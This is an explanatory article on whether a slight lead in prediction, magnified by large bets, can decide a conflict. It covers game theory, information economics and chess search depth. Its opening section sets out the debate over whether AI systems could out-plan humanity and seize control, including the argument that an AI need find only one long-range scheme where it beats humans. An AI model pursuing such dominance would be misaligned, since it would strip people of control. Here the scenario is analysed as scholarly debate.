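# Whether a small lead in prediction can decide a conflict, and how leverage magnifies small edges

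## The argument that a slight lead in foresight is enough

One side in a conflict has a prediction advantage when its forecasts are more accurate than its rival's, reach further ahead, or arrive sooner. Armies pay for spies and weather stations to gain this advantage, and trading firms pay for data and fast cables. People have long asked how large the advantage must be to decide the outcome, and the question has come up again in the debate over artificial intelligence (AI) because some people expect AI systems to forecast better than any human. On one view, a competitor that cannot see far into the future can still win if it sees slightly further than its opponent and can stake a great deal on what it sees.

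That view emerged as a reply to a 2022 essay by the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman. *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* disputed the scenario in which AI systems with long-term goals out-plan humanity and seize control. Barak and Edelman granted that AI would overtake people in software engineering, hacking, marketing and parts of scientific discovery. They doubted that it would be similarly superior in strategy, the work of chief executives and heads of government, because better information processing helps less as the horizon lengthens. Prediction errors grow with distance and many real systems are chaotic, so the most sophisticated forecaster eventually does no better than a rule of thumb. Weather forecasts follow this pattern, and Barak and Edelman thought that macroeconomic forecasts do too. They also cited scores from the Swedish army's entrance examinations,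 in which the heads of large companies had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean and doctors about 1.2, although the company heads make longer-range decisions and earn more. They concluded that an AI engineer would be much more useful than an AI chief executive, and that a world full of advanced AI, with humans using AI tools of their own, would still have many competitors and no single dominant system.

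Barak and Edelman also posted the essay on LessWrong, an online forum that often discusses AI risk. One commenter found their account of how forecasts fade compelling but rejected the conclusion. The commenter objected that gains in predictive ability can bring disproportionate benefits, since one often need only be one step ahead of an adversary to defeat it and take the whole prize, such as a market or geopolitical dominance. For example, an army that can forecast the weather one day further ahead might gain a great deal, and an investor with better forecasts of asset prices can make a fortune. In a shorter version of the reply, the commenter argued more generally that slight advantages in prediction could be decisive because people can place large, highly leveraged bets on future outcomes. The weather example at least has some institutional support. NSF NCAR, the American atmospheric research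 centre, which does forecasting work for the Pentagon, has written that detailed knowledge of the atmosphere gives commanders "an important advantage", which is a weaker claim than the commenter's.

### Edges, stakes and horizons

The commenter's vocabulary comes from betting and finance, where an *edge* is the expected gain per unit staked. In an even-money bet, the winner gains an amount equal to the stake and the loser forfeits the stake. Someone who wins with probability p therefore has an edge of p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. At p = 0.52, the edge is 0.04, an average gain of four pence per pound staked, even though the bettor loses 48% of the time.

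Being right about the odds earns nothing if the other party is equally right about them. Suppose a rival believes that some event has probability q, and offers odds that would be fair if q were correct: a winning stake of one unit then earns (1 − q)/q. If the true probability is p, the expected gain from betting on the event is

p(1 − q)/q − (1 − p) = p/q − 1.

When p and q are equal, the edge is zero. If the rival puts the chance of an event at 10 per cent and it is really 12, the edge is 0.20, although the event is unlikely on either estimate and neither side can say whether it will happen. The edge depends on the gap between the two forecasts, which can be wide even when both forecasters are quite uncertain.

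In a *zero-sum game*, one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Private bets and chess games are zero-sum. A war usually is not, because both armies can end up ruined and both governments may have reasons to stop.

*Leverage* means taking a position larger than one's own capital, usually with borrowed money. An investor with £100 might borrow £900 and buy £1,000 of shares. Ignoring interest, she gains £10, a tenth of her capital, if the shares rise by 1 per cent, and loses all her capital if they fall by 10 per cent. The argument about conflict depends on a looser sense of the word, which is risking far more on an outcome than one could lose repeatedly and still recover. A general who commits his only reserve to a single attack is leveraged in this sense, because he has no reserve for a second attack if the first fails.

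The *forecast horizon* is how far ahead a forecast still beats a simple baseline such as the historical average. A meteorologist can easily improve on the seasonal average when forecasting tomorrow's temperature, but not when forecasting the temperature on the same date next year. Barak and Edelman sketched the idea as a graph, which they called a cartoon and did not base on data. In it, the skill needed to make the best possible forecast rises as the date gets further away, then falls back beyond the horizon, where a rule of thumb works as well as anything. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion preferred to plot the gap between a stronger forecaster and a weaker one. That gap is small for near events, which both get right, and for remote ones, which nobody predicts well. It is widest in between, so that is where one should look for a lead.

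### The argument, premise by premise

The commenter's reply is a handful of lines and leaves one step unstated. Written out in full, it runs as follows.

1. Foresight can still improve beyond that of the best humans.
2. In a conflict, what counts is being ahead of the rival, whatever the absolute accuracy of either side.
3. The side with the lead can turn it into action in time.
4. That side can raise its stakes until a small edge yields a large gain.

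Therefore a slight lead in foresight can be decisive.

The commenter took premise 1 from another participant, who saw no reason to believe that evolution had brought human brains anywhere near the limits of performance. The argument needs this premise when an AI system competes against the best human forecasters, because the AI can have a lead only if it is possible to forecast better than they do. For two human armies or investment funds, the argument can start at premise 2, since one can have better foresight than the other even if both fall well short of the best possible. Barak and Edelman did not deny that AI systems could outpredict humans. They expected these systems to have a "sweet spot" at horizons that are not too long, and their doubts concerned long-range strategy.

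The two sides disagree mainly about premise 2, because they judge forecasters differently. Barak and Edelman ask how much extra sophistication improves a forecaster's accuracy over a baseline, while the commenter compares the forecaster with an opponent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best human answers some class of yes-or-no questions about next month correctly 51 per cent of the time, and an AI system 53 per cent. Both are only slightly better than a coin toss, and the AI system's additional computing power has added almost nothing to its accuracy. But the AI system is still ahead of the human, and under premise 2 only that lead matters. The premise is most plausible in a zero-sum game, where accuracy is useful to a side only for doing better than the other. It is less obvious where both sides can lose, since two governments that equally misjudge the harm a war would do them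 have no advantage over each other and may both regret fighting it.

Premise 3 is the unstated step, and the weather example depends on it. One more day of warning helps an army that can load its ships within a day, but not one that needs a week. The lead must be long enough for the side that has it to act differently, and that side must have the means to do so. An investor who knows that a share will rise tomorrow but has neither cash nor credit cannot profit from that advantage.

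The argument gets from "slight" to "decisive" through premise 4. At an edge of 0.04, a stake of £100 has an expected gain of £4, and a stake of £1 million has an expected gain of £40,000. The forecast is the same at both stakes, and so is the 52 per cent chance of winning. A bettor can also make more of a small edge by placing many separate bets instead of one enormous one, but the commenter wrote only of size and leverage. In either case, somebody has to accept the other side of the bet. In a market this is whoever sells the shares, but in a war an army can stake everything on an attack without the enemy's agreement.

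The commenter wrote that one "often" need only be a step ahead and that slight advantages "could" be decisive. Taken literally, this claim would be true if there were one real case of a small lead deciding a conflict. It works as an objection to Barak and Edelman only if such cases are common, or if a competitor with a slight lead can find and choose them. A reader who commented under the essay on Barak's blog argued for the second possibility, saying that an AI system has only to find one kind of long-range scheme at which it has a significant advantage over humans, so Barak and Edelman must show that every such scheme would fail.

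### More accurate, further ahead, or earlier

Seeing "slightly further" is only one way to be ahead in prediction; a forecast can also be more accurate or arrive sooner. Two bakers guess each evening how many loaves they will sell the next morning, and one is usually within five loaves, the other within twenty. The better baker's lead is purely one of accuracy, because both guess at the same hour about the same morning. Reach matters more for hay, which needs several dry days between cutting and baling. A farmer who can forecast the weather five days out can cut with some confidence, while a neighbour who can forecast it only two days out has to gamble, even if both are equally good at forecasting tomorrow. Timing matters when two households receive the same storm warning, because the one that reads it at breakfast can buy batteries, while the one that reads it in the afternoon finds the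 shelf empty.

These leads overlap. A longer horizon always brings earlier word of a given event. Someone who can forecast five days ahead learns of Saturday's storm on Monday, while someone who can forecast only four days ahead learns of it on Tuesday. But earlier word doesn't always come from a longer horizon, since the household that read the warning first can see no further ahead than the other. Greater accuracy also tends to lengthen the horizon, because a forecast that is more accurate at every range stays better than the baseline for more days ahead.

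The commenter's weather example describes a lead in reach, and the asset price example describes mainly a lead in accuracy. Being "one step ahead" of an adversary is harder to classify. The commenter also called it depth of planning, which suggests *lookahead depth*, the number of future moves and replies that a planner works through before acting. This is a different skill from forecasting. A general may have a flawless ten-day weather forecast and never consider how the enemy will respond to seeing his ships leave harbour. An opponent can also change his plans if he suspects that someone has forecast them, whereas a forecast has no effect on the weather.

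### What "decisive" can mean

In the weakest sense, a lead is decisive if it settles one contest. For example, when two couples bid for the same house, the couple with the slightly better guess at the other's limit gets it, though they may still lose the next one they bid on.

A lead can also settle a long rivalry through small gains that add up. If the two bakers have shops across the street from each other, the more accurate one throws away less bread every day and runs out less often, and after ten years the other shop may well have closed. A lead can decide a rivalry this way only if it lasts, or if winning an early contest gives the winner something that helps in later ones.

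The most demanding sense is a lead large enough to dominate all rivals together, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a *decisive strategic advantage*. Dominating them together is much harder than beating each in turn, because rivals who would lose separately may combine.

The commenter's examples cover all of these. An extra day's warning of the weather might decide a battle. Dominance of a market ends a rivalry, and geopolitical dominance, depending on how complete it is, comes close to Bostrom's sense. Barak and Edelman denied only that one AI system would come to dominate all others. They expected conflict and competition to continue, with advanced technology on every side. AI systems could win many separate contests in such a world without any one of them ruling it.

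## What predicting an opponent is worth in game theory

A rival who suspects that someone is forecasting him can try to become unpredictable. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, shows precisely how much this protects him. It also qualifies the premise that what counts is being ahead of the rival, because the value of a lead in prediction depends on the opponent. The value ranges from nothing, even for an enormous lead, to a great deal for a single glimpse of the opponent's next move.

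### Matching pennies and the fair coin

In matching pennies, two players each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails and then show it. One player keeps both coins if they match, and the other keeps both if they differ. Each round is an even-money bet of a penny, so a player who correctly guesses the rival's side with probability p has an edge of 2p − 1 pence per round. At 55 per cent, that is an average gain of ten pence over a hundred rounds.

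The rival's habits limit p. Suppose he shows heads with probability h, independently from round to round. Someone who knows h can do no better than guess the more likely side every time, which is right with probability h or 1 − h, whichever is larger. If the rival shows heads 55 per cent of the time, knowing h is worth 0.10 a round, and no further insight into his mind will raise that. If he tosses the coin instead, h is one half, and anyone will guess right half the time.

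John von Neumann proved in 1928 that a similar protection exists in every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of options. Each such game has a value, v. One player has a *mixed strategy*, a choice made at random with fixed probabilities, that earns at least v on average whatever the opponent does. The opponent has a mixed strategy that concedes no more than v on average. If x and y are the two players' mixed strategies and G(x, y) is the first player's average gain, then

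max over x of [min over y of G(x, y)] = min over y of [max over x of G(x, y)] = v.

*Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2008) describes the value v as the fair amount for the first player to pay the second for the right to play. In matching pennies v is zero, and a player can guarantee that result on average by tossing the coin. This works even if the opponent learns the probabilities, because knowing that a coin is fair doesn't help the opponent predict how it will land.

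This guarantee holds only on average, so a player who randomises perfectly can still lose the round that matters most to him. Randomising also doesn't improve a bad position. An outnumbered army may be playing a game whose value to it is well below zero, and randomising only stops the enemy from gaining even more through prediction.

Randomising also has a drawback, because a player who chooses moves at random can't exploit a predictable opponent. In *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013) point to programming contests in rock–paper–scissors, where random play earns only an average score. The champion program of 2000 looked for regularities in its opponents' moves and allowed for the possibility that they were doing the same to it. They also cite experiments in which people proved poor at producing random sequences and played rock–paper–scissors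 in non-random ways. A good predictor can therefore have an advantage over someone who chooses moves without a random device, but that advantage disappears, however large it was, once the opponent starts using one.

### Inference and interception

In matching pennies, a player who can see the rival's coin in a mirror wins every round, even if the rival chose heads or tails at random. This is *interception*, learning a choice the opponent has already made rather than inferring it from his habits. Randomising protects against inference but not against interception, which only secrecy can stop.

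The score alone may not show whether a player is winning because her rival favours heads or because she can see his coin in a mirror. Suppose the mirror shows her the coin in one round out of ten and she guesses blindly in the other nine. She is right with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5, which is 0.55, so her edge is again 0.10. A rival who notices that he is losing ten pence every hundred rounds may start tossing the coin instead of choosing a side. This will stop his losses if his fondness for heads caused them, but he will keep losing at the same rate if the mirror did.

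Many real decisions leave traces before they take effect. A general may toss a coin to choose between a northern and a southern road, but he must then send lorries with bridging equipment up the chosen road, and an enemy who notices them can work out which road he chose. A better analyst can detect fainter traces, so skill in prediction can still help against an opponent who randomises. The general can defend against this kind of prediction by hiding the lorries, or by choosing so late that the enemy has no time to respond.

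### A city, a town and one guard

We can use a slightly larger game to compare what these kinds of knowledge are worth. A defender has one guard to protect two targets, a city and a town. An attacker gains 3 from an unguarded city, 1 from an unguarded town and 0 from a guarded target, and the defender loses whatever the attacker gains.

Let g be the probability that the guard is at the city. An attack on the city gains 3(1 − g) on average. An attack on the town gains g, because the town is open exactly when the guard is at the city. The attacker will choose whichever is larger, so the defender does best to make them equal:

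3(1 − g) = g, which gives g = 3/4.

The defender guards the city three times in four, and either attack then gains 0.75 on average. By a similar calculation, the attacker goes for the city one time in four. The value of the game is 0.75.

If the attacker can only infer where the guard will be, he earns more than this when the defender strays from the right proportions. A defender who guards the city just 60 per cent of the time loses 1.2 per attack to someone who notices and always attacks the city. If the defender guards it exactly 75 per cent of the time, the attacker gains nothing by studying the guard's past movements.

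Now suppose the attacker has a spy who reports where the guard is before each attack, so the attacker always hits the unguarded target. If the defender doesn't know about the spy and keeps to the old proportions, the attacker gains 1 three times in four and 3 one time in four, an average of 1.5. If the defender does know, he always guards the city, because he would lose 3 whenever he guarded the town. The attacker then gains 1 from the town every time.

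| What the attacker knows | What the defender believes | Guard at the city | Attacker's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | There is no leak | 3 times in 4 | 0.75 |
| The guard's position | There is no leak | 3 times in 4 | 1.50 |
| The guard's position | There is a leak | Always | 1.00 |
| Nothing | There is a leak | Always | 1.00 |

The spy's reports add 0.25 to the attacker's gain if the defender knows about them, and keeping them secret adds another 0.5, twice as much. The attacker can gain the first 0.25 even without a spy. If the defender wrongly believes there is one, he will keep the guard at the city, and an attacker who realises this can take the town.

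The attacker loses nothing if the defender only mildly suspects a spy. Moving the guard permanently to the city reduces the defender's loss by 0.5 per attack if there is a spy and increases it by 0.25 if there isn't. If the probability of a spy is s, the move helps on average only when 0.5s is greater than 0.25(1 − s), which means s must exceed one third. Below that, the defender does best to carry on as before, and the spy keeps his full value to the attacker.

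### How using a secret reveals it

A defender who keeps records will soon have reason to suspect a spy, because the attacker succeeds too often. When both sides choose at random, an attacker without a spy runs into the guard in three attacks out of eight on average, while an attacker with a spy never does. The chance of avoiding the guard ten times in a row without a spy is (5/8)¹⁰, or a little under 1 per cent.

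The attacker can delay this by ignoring some of the reports. If he acts on one in five and otherwise attacks at random in the same proportions as before, he gains 0.9 on average and meets the guard in 30 per cent of attacks instead of 37.5 per cent. The defender would need to see well over a hundred attacks to tell that difference from chance. To be completely safe, the attacker must still meet the guard in 37.5 per cent of attacks, but his average gain then falls back to 0.75, the same as without a spy. Wartime codebreakers have also had to choose between acting on what they knew and hiding that they knew it.

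Robert Aumann, Michael Maschler and Richard Stearns worked out the theory of this dilemma between 1965 and 1968, while researching arms control negotiations. Aumann's *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* collects their papers. In the basic model, two players repeat a zero-sum game many times. Chance fixes the payoffs at the start, and only one player learns what they are. After each round, both players see what the other did.

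Renault gives an example equivalent to this game. A fair coin decides which of two doors will count for the whole game, and only the informed player learns the result. In each round both players choose a door. The informed player scores a point if both chose the door that counts, but a scorekeeper announces the points only at the end. In a single round, the informed player should choose the door that counts, for an average score of one half. In a longer game, the other player sees that choice and avoids the door from then on, so the informed player scores nothing more. If the informed player instead ignores what he knows and tosses a coin every round, he averages a quarter of a point per round, whatever the opponent does. Over twenty rounds, using his knowledge immediately guarantees an average total of half a point, while concealing it throughout guarantees five. If he conceals it for nineteen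 rounds and uses it in the last, he averages five and a quarter, only a quarter of a point more than if he had known nothing.

The opponent's estimate of the hidden fact moves whenever the informed player's choices depend on that fact. In the door game, the estimate starts at one half, and the squares of its later movements add up, on average, to at most a quarter, however long the game lasts. The average movement per round over T rounds is therefore at most 1/(2√T), which is 0.05 over a hundred rounds and 0.005 over ten thousand. So in nearly all the rounds of a long game, either the informed player is acting almost as if he knew nothing, or the opponent has already found out.

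The informed player sometimes does better by revealing part of what he knows than by hiding all of it. Let u(q) be the value of the game when the informed player ignores his knowledge and the opponent puts the probability of one state at q. Aumann and Maschler proved that the long-run value of the repeated game is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below u. In the door game u(q) is q(1 − q), which is already concave, so partial disclosure gains nothing and the value at q = 1/2 is 1/4. In another of Renault's examples, full disclosure and full concealment both guarantee zero, but partial disclosure can guarantee 1 per round. The informed player chooses one row of the payoff table with probability 3/4 in one state and 1/4 in the other, then plays whichever row he picked in every round. The opponent's estimate moves to 3/4 or 1/4 and stays there. In some games the informed player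 can use his knowledge openly and lose nothing, because in each state he has a safe move that remains safe after the opponent works out why he chose it.

*Repeated Games with Lack of Information and SR players* shows that the informed player earns the same from a succession of short-lived opponents as from one patient opponent, provided everyone observes past play. Bar Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025) extended part of the theory to games scored by something other than the long-run average. In these games, the informed player's best guarantee still follows the concave formula, but the opponent may be unable to hold the gain down to that level, so the game may have no value in von Neumann's sense.

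These theorems assume an opponent who sees the moves and knows that the other player is informed. An opponent who has never considered the possibility of a spy will learn much more slowly. Where the theorems apply, they give some support to making large bets, because a secret that is lost once used is worth most to a player who can save it for the round with the highest stakes. They also count against making many small bets. Many bets make a small edge reliable, but each one helps the opponent discover the source of the edge.

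### One step ahead of the crowd

To predict others without intercepting their plans, a player has to judge how they think, including what they expect him to do. Economists study this with a guessing game in which everyone in a group names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize.

A player who expects the others to guess at random expects an average of 50 and should say about 33. One who expects the others to say 33 should say 22, and one who expects them to say 22 should say 15. Economists call this *level-k reasoning*. A level-k player assumes that everyone else is at level k − 1 and picks the best reply. A level-0 player chooses at random or picks a number that stands out. If the reasoning continues indefinitely, the numbers shrink towards zero. Zero is the game's only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which no player would gain by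 changing their own number.

*Unraveling in Guessing Games* (Nagel, 1995) reports on 67 people who played this game in four sessions of 15 to 18 players, with a prize of 20 German marks (about $13) for each round. The overall average guess in the first round was 36.73, so the best choice was about 24.5. A guess of 22 missed that by about 2.5, a guess of 33 by 8.5, and a guess of 15 by 9.5. Nobody chose zero, the number that rational players would all end up choosing. A guess of zero would have missed by about 24.5, almost as much as a guess of 50.

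About a quarter of the players guessed close to 22. Across all Nagel's sessions, including some with a target of half or four-thirds of the average, only 6 to 10 per cent of players reasoned three steps or more. The average guess implied slightly less than one step of reasoning. The winning choice was by definition one step beyond the average, so players who reasoned further than that overshot.

Each group played four rounds and saw all the results after each one. Guesses fell, and by the last round the four sessions' averages lay between 3 and 17. Nagel found no support for the idea that players were learning to reason more deeply. Counting from the previous round's average instead of 50, the most common choice was still two steps down, and two steps remained close to the best choice in most sessions until the last round. The lead needed to win hardly changed, even though the winning number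 moved a long way in four rounds. Nagel thought that players were correcting their last error, guessing lower if they had been too high and higher if they had been too low.

Overshooting is a danger in this game because many players set the average. With only two players, as Nagel notes, zero can never do worse than any other number. The lower guess always wins, so reasoning too many steps ahead does no harm. In other two-player games, it can make a player lose. Suppose a rock–paper–scissors player is about to choose rock. An opponent who thinks one step ahead of him chooses paper and wins. An opponent who overestimates him by one step expects paper, chooses scissors, and loses.

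### Agents that model one another

De Weerd and his co-authors wanted to know whether people might have evolved *theory of mind*, the ability to reason about other minds, because it helped them to compete. They wrote programs with different amounts of this ability and had them play four zero-sum games. Three were versions of rock–paper–scissors: the ordinary game, a five-move game in which each move loses to exactly one other, and a five-move game in which each move loses to two others. The fourth was a bidding game in which each player has tokens numbered 1 to 5 and spends one per round, and the higher token wins the round.

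A zero-order agent assumes that the opponent will repeat what she has done before and plays the best reply. A first-order agent works out what it would do in the place of a zero-order opponent, then replies to that. A second-order agent treats the opponent as first-order, and so on. An agent doesn't have to play at its highest order. It begins as if it were zero-order and keeps a weight for each order it can use, raising the weight when that order predicts correctly and lowering it when it doesn't. A setting between 0 and 1 determines how quickly the agent revises its weights and beliefs.

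In each version of rock–paper–scissors, the researchers matched agents against opponents one order below them in trials of 20 games, and averaged 500 trials for every pair of learning speeds. In the ordinary game, first-order agents beat zero-order ones at almost any learning speed above 0.1, and won nearly every round when both sides learned quickly. Second-order agents beat first-order ones by slightly less. Third-order agents had only a small advantage over second-order ones, and could even lose on average if they learned quickly and their opponents learned slowly. Fourth-order agents had no advantage over third-order ones, and whichever agent learned faster tended to win.

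The researchers suspected that three moves might be too few for deeper reasoning to matter, because the predictions start to repeat after three steps. With five moves, third-order agents did better against opponents that didn't learn, but the gains still faded at the same point. The gains also faded in the bidding game, which requires planning over several rounds. On a scale where 1 is the best possible result, third-order agents there averaged more than 0.1 only against opponents that never learned, and fourth-order agents gained nothing. A lead of more than one order over the opponent produced much the same results as a lead of one.

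The gains fade because the losing agent keeps changing its strategy. When a third-order agent meets a second-order one, both gradually move up to second-order play. The second-order agent can then no longer model its opponent. All its predictions fail, its weights on the higher orders fall, and it drifts back to zero-order play. The third-order agent drops to first-order play to exploit this, but the second-order agent can recognise first-order play, so it moves back up. These constant changes make the second-order agent hard to predict, which gives it some of the protection that another player would get by choosing at random.

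The version with two winning replies to every move supports this explanation. An agent with two equally good replies is harder to predict, and theory of mind brought a smaller benefit in that version. De Weerd and his co-authors suggest that agents could also protect themselves by being a little less rational, choosing better moves more often than worse ones, but not always. All the gains in these simulations depend on opponents that always play what looks best to them. Against an opponent choosing uniformly at random, agents of every order would have averaged zero in the rock–paper–scissors games. The researchers also found that in a game as simple as ordinary rock–paper–scissors, remembering the opponent's past behaviour seemed to work better than modelling her thoughts.

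People tend not to use their full ability to reason about opponents, which may give more scope to a rival who thinks one step further. According to *Training the use of theory of mind using artificial agents*, the evidence suggests that people do not spontaneously reason about others' reasoning in strategic games, even when it would benefit them greatly. In later simulations by de Weerd, theory of mind brought higher scores in environments where more features changed over time, because agents without it found others' behaviour harder to predict there. The simulations partly support the view that one step ahead is often enough. The first step or two can bring a large advantage over a predictable opponent, but the advantage doesn't keep growing with each further step.

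### When the better predictor does worse

Better prediction cannot lower a player's guaranteed average in a zero-sum game, even if the opponent knows about it. The player can always ignore the forecast and play the old mixed strategy, which still guarantees the old value. In the city-and-town game, a spy raised the attacker's gain from 0.75 to 1 even though the defender knew about the spy. That guarantee offers little protection outside zero-sum games, because it may be much less than the player would have got from an opponent who thought him a poor predictor.

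In a game Slepnev described in 2011, two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, both get nothing. One player is a human, and the other is a program that can simulate her perfectly. She knows this, and reasons that if she writes 9, the program will predict it and write 1, since a dollar is better than nothing. She writes 9 and gets $9, and the program gets $1. Soares and Fallenstein discussed the game in 2015, and the forum post *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes their account.

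The program correctly forecasts the human's choice and replies correctly to it, but does badly because she can count on both. She is like someone who writes down 9, shows it to the other player and leaves the room. Commenters on the post compared this to chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who has decided not to swerve will beat an opponent who can read his mind.

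A predictor can be exploited this way even if it is only slightly more accurate than a coin flip. The post describes a version in which the numbers run from 0 to 3 and must not add up to more than 3, so the choice is between 1 and 2. A player who writes 1 gets $1 whether the opponent writes 1 or 2. A player who writes 2 gets $2 if the predictor foresees this and writes 1, and nothing if it mistakenly expects a 1 and writes 2. If the predictor is right with probability p, writing 2 earns 2p dollars on average, which is more than $1 when p exceeds one half. At 51 per cent, the player who writes 2 averages $1.02 and the predictor averages 51 cents.

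Some commenters objected that the human is a good predictor too, since she correctly foresees what the program will do. She does, but she needs to know only one fact about the program, while it needs a full simulation of her. Another commenter asked why the program doesn't change itself to always write 9. If it could do so first, and convince the human that it had, their roles would be reversed. The advantage in this game goes to whoever can commit first, and a player known to adjust its choice to every forecast has not committed to any choice.

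Foresight can also be harmful when everyone shares it. In *The Private and Social Value of Information*, the economist Hirshleifer (1971) imagined a community of identical people who own claims to corn. Each has 100 units now and will have 200 next year if conditions are good (probability 0.6) or 80 if they are bad. They can trade claims to corn in either event, but they can't store corn or grow more. A claim to one unit in a good year costs 0.3 units of present corn, and a claim to one unit in a bad year costs 0.5.

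If one person secretly learns that the year will be good, he can sell his 80 bad-year claims for 40 units of present corn and use those to buy 133 more good-year claims. He then ends up with 333 units next year instead of 200. If everyone learns the same thing before trading, bad-year claims become worthless, so nobody can sell them and everyone ends up with the 200 units they would have had anyway. The one person's gain comes entirely from people who did not have the forecast, so the forecast is worth nothing to the community as a whole.

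The secret forecaster can do better still by spending everything he owns on good-year claims at the old price and then announcing the news. The price of those claims then rises from 0.3 to 0.5, which raises his wealth from 200 to 333 units of present corn. Unlike the attacker with a spy, he profits from revealing what he knows, as long as he bets first. Hirshleifer added that such profits depend on how much the forecaster can bet, and that someone acting alone may have very little to stake.

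When people's prospects differ, a public forecast can leave all of them worse off. Suppose two farmers face an equal chance of a wet or a dry year. One will harvest 150 sacks if it is wet and 50 if it is dry, and the other the reverse. Before anyone knows the weather, they can agree to pool their harvests and take 100 sacks each. If a perfect forecast comes out before they sign, the farmer with the good year ahead has no reason to share. Until the forecast comes out, each farmer therefore faces an even chance of ending up with 150 sacks or 50. Under the logarithmic measure of satisfaction that Hirshleifer uses, in which equal percentage changes matter equally, that gamble is worth the same as a guaranteed 86.6 sacks. Each farmer would therefore give up as many as 13 sacks to delay the forecast until they had signed. Hirshleifer concluded more generally that risk-averse people in this position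 would pay a knowledgeable outsider to stay silent until they had traded.

He made an exception for information that people can use to produce more. If the farmers could plant a different crop after hearing the forecast, the larger harvest might outweigh the lost insurance. *The Two Faces of Information* analyses a similar trade-off in a model of a whole economy. Public information helps people protect themselves against shocks but makes it harder for them to share risks through trade. Where sharing would have protected them better, the information makes society worse off, even when it is accurate and free.

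## What one more step of lookahead is worth in chess and planning

Both players in a chess game can see the whole board, so they differ mostly in how well they judge a position and how accurately they work out what will follow from each move. Chess programs look ahead in steps that an experimenter can count, so chess is a good place to measure what one more step is worth.

### How a program looks ahead

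Chess programmers count lookahead depth in *plies*. One ply is a single move by one player, so a move and its reply make two. A program that searches three plies deep lists all its legal moves, every reply to each move, and every answer to each reply. This branching list is the *game tree*. The program then scores the position at the end of each branch with an *evaluation function*, a formula that estimates which side is better off based on factors such as the pieces each has left. Finally, it works backwards through the tree, keeping the move that is best for itself on its own turns and the move that is worst for itself on the opponent's turns.

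Searching one more ply can change whether a move looks good. Suppose a program can capture a pawn with its queen. At one ply, the pawn looks free. At two plies, the program finds that the opponent can take the queen. At three, it may find that taking the queen allows checkmate, which makes the capture good again.

The tree of possible moves grows quickly, since a typical position has thirty or more legal moves. Programs save time by skipping branches that cannot affect the choice, but searching deeper still takes much longer. Chess Programming Wiki's *Depth* cites an estimate by the programmer Ed Schröder that his program ProDeo needs about twice as long for each extra ply. To search one ply deeper than an otherwise identical rival, it would need about twice the time or a computer about twice as fast.

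### What the extra ply wins

Researchers isolate the effect of depth by matching a program against a copy of itself that searches one ply deeper. *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess* (Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues, 1997) put the deeper copy's score at roughly 80 per cent of the available points, where a win earns one point and a draw half. In Othello and checkers, each further ply brought a smaller benefit than the one before. Junghanns and colleagues argued that the benefit shrinks in chess too, although several chess experiments had seemed to show that it was constant.

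Ernst Heinz tested the value of searching one ply (a single move by one side) deeper on a larger scale with Fritz 6, one of the strongest commercial chess programs of its time. He ran seven matches, from 6 plies against 5 up to 12 against 11, each with at least 1,050 games. With a calibration match, he had 17,150 games, enough to show with 95 per cent confidence that the benefit of an extra ply shrank as the program searched deeper.

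Chess players usually express such gains in Elo points, the units of the rating system that predicts results between players. If a player's rating is d points above the opponent's, then

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)), or about 64 per cent. A lead of 200 points gives 76 per cent, and 400 gives 91. The 80 per cent that Junghanns and colleagues reported corresponds to a lead of about 240 points.

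Schröder, posting as Rebel in *Diminishing return*, reported a much smaller gain at greater depth. ProDeo gained 93 points by searching 15 plies instead of 14, which means an expected score of about 63 per cent. The match had only 101 games, so the margin of error is roughly 60 points either way. A contributor to another forum thread, *Diminishing returns of increasing search depth*, estimated that doubling the thinking time gained about 70 points and guessed informally that it would gain 50 by 2017. A 50-point gain would still mean an expected score of 57 per cent.

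One objection to reading such figures as diminishing returns is that going from 5 plies to 6 adds 20 per cent to the depth, while going from 14 to 15 adds only 7 per cent. A different test, suggested in a comment in the Chess Programming Wiki's entry, is whether a 6-ply search beats a 5-ply search more often than a 12-ply search beats a 10-ply search. The objection doesn't support the idea that one step ahead is enough, because a fixed lead of one step still counts for less as both sides see further. Guid and Bratko (2007) ran three programs on more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games and found that the pattern of diminishing returns also depended on how good the position was and on the quality of the program's evaluation function.

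### Why draws matter

A player with an expected score of 64 per cent may win far fewer than 64 games in a hundred. If there are no draws, the player wins 64 and loses 36. If there are 60 draws, the player wins 34 and loses 6. Wins exceed losses by 28 in both cases, an edge of 0.28 a game, but in the second case the stronger player has only a 34 per cent chance of winning a given game.

Draws are common in top-level chess because the game is probably a draw with perfect play. In a level position, a deeper search may find no winning move, because none exists unless the opponent makes a mistake. After seven games of the 2026 world championship match, Javokhir Sindarov led Gukesh Dommaraju by two wins to none, with five draws. Defector's *Javokhir Sindarov Is Putting The Pressure On Gukesh Dommaraju* (2026) traces the first win to an endgame miscalculation.

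### Giving away a queen

Chess also offers a way to measure how much skill can make up for weaker forces. A strong player can give a weaker one odds by starting with pieces missing. The traditional count values a pawn at 1 point, a knight or bishop at 3, a rook at 5 and a queen at 9.

*When do brains beat brawn in chess*, a LessWrong post from 2023, describes its author's games against Stockfish 14, a program far stronger than any human, with Stockfish starting without some of its pieces. The author was an amateur with an estimated rating of about 1100, and Stockfish's rating was 3549. At that gap, the Elo formula gives the amateur about one chance in 1.3 million in an ordinary game. With Stockfish's queen missing, the amateur won nine games out of ten. With two bishops missing, the two sides won about equally often. With a rook missing, the amateur lost about 20 games before drawing one,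 and needed some 30 more to win. With a knight missing, Stockfish won every game.

The amateur tried to avoid blunders and exchange pieces whenever possible. At queen odds, the amateur began with 39 points of material against Stockfish's 30. Exchanging all the knights and bishops would make it 27 against 18, which would raise the amateur's advantage from 30 to 50 per cent and leave Stockfish with fewer pieces for setting traps. An extra rook was less useful because it starts in a corner and usually enters the game late, and by then Stockfish had won back much of the difference.

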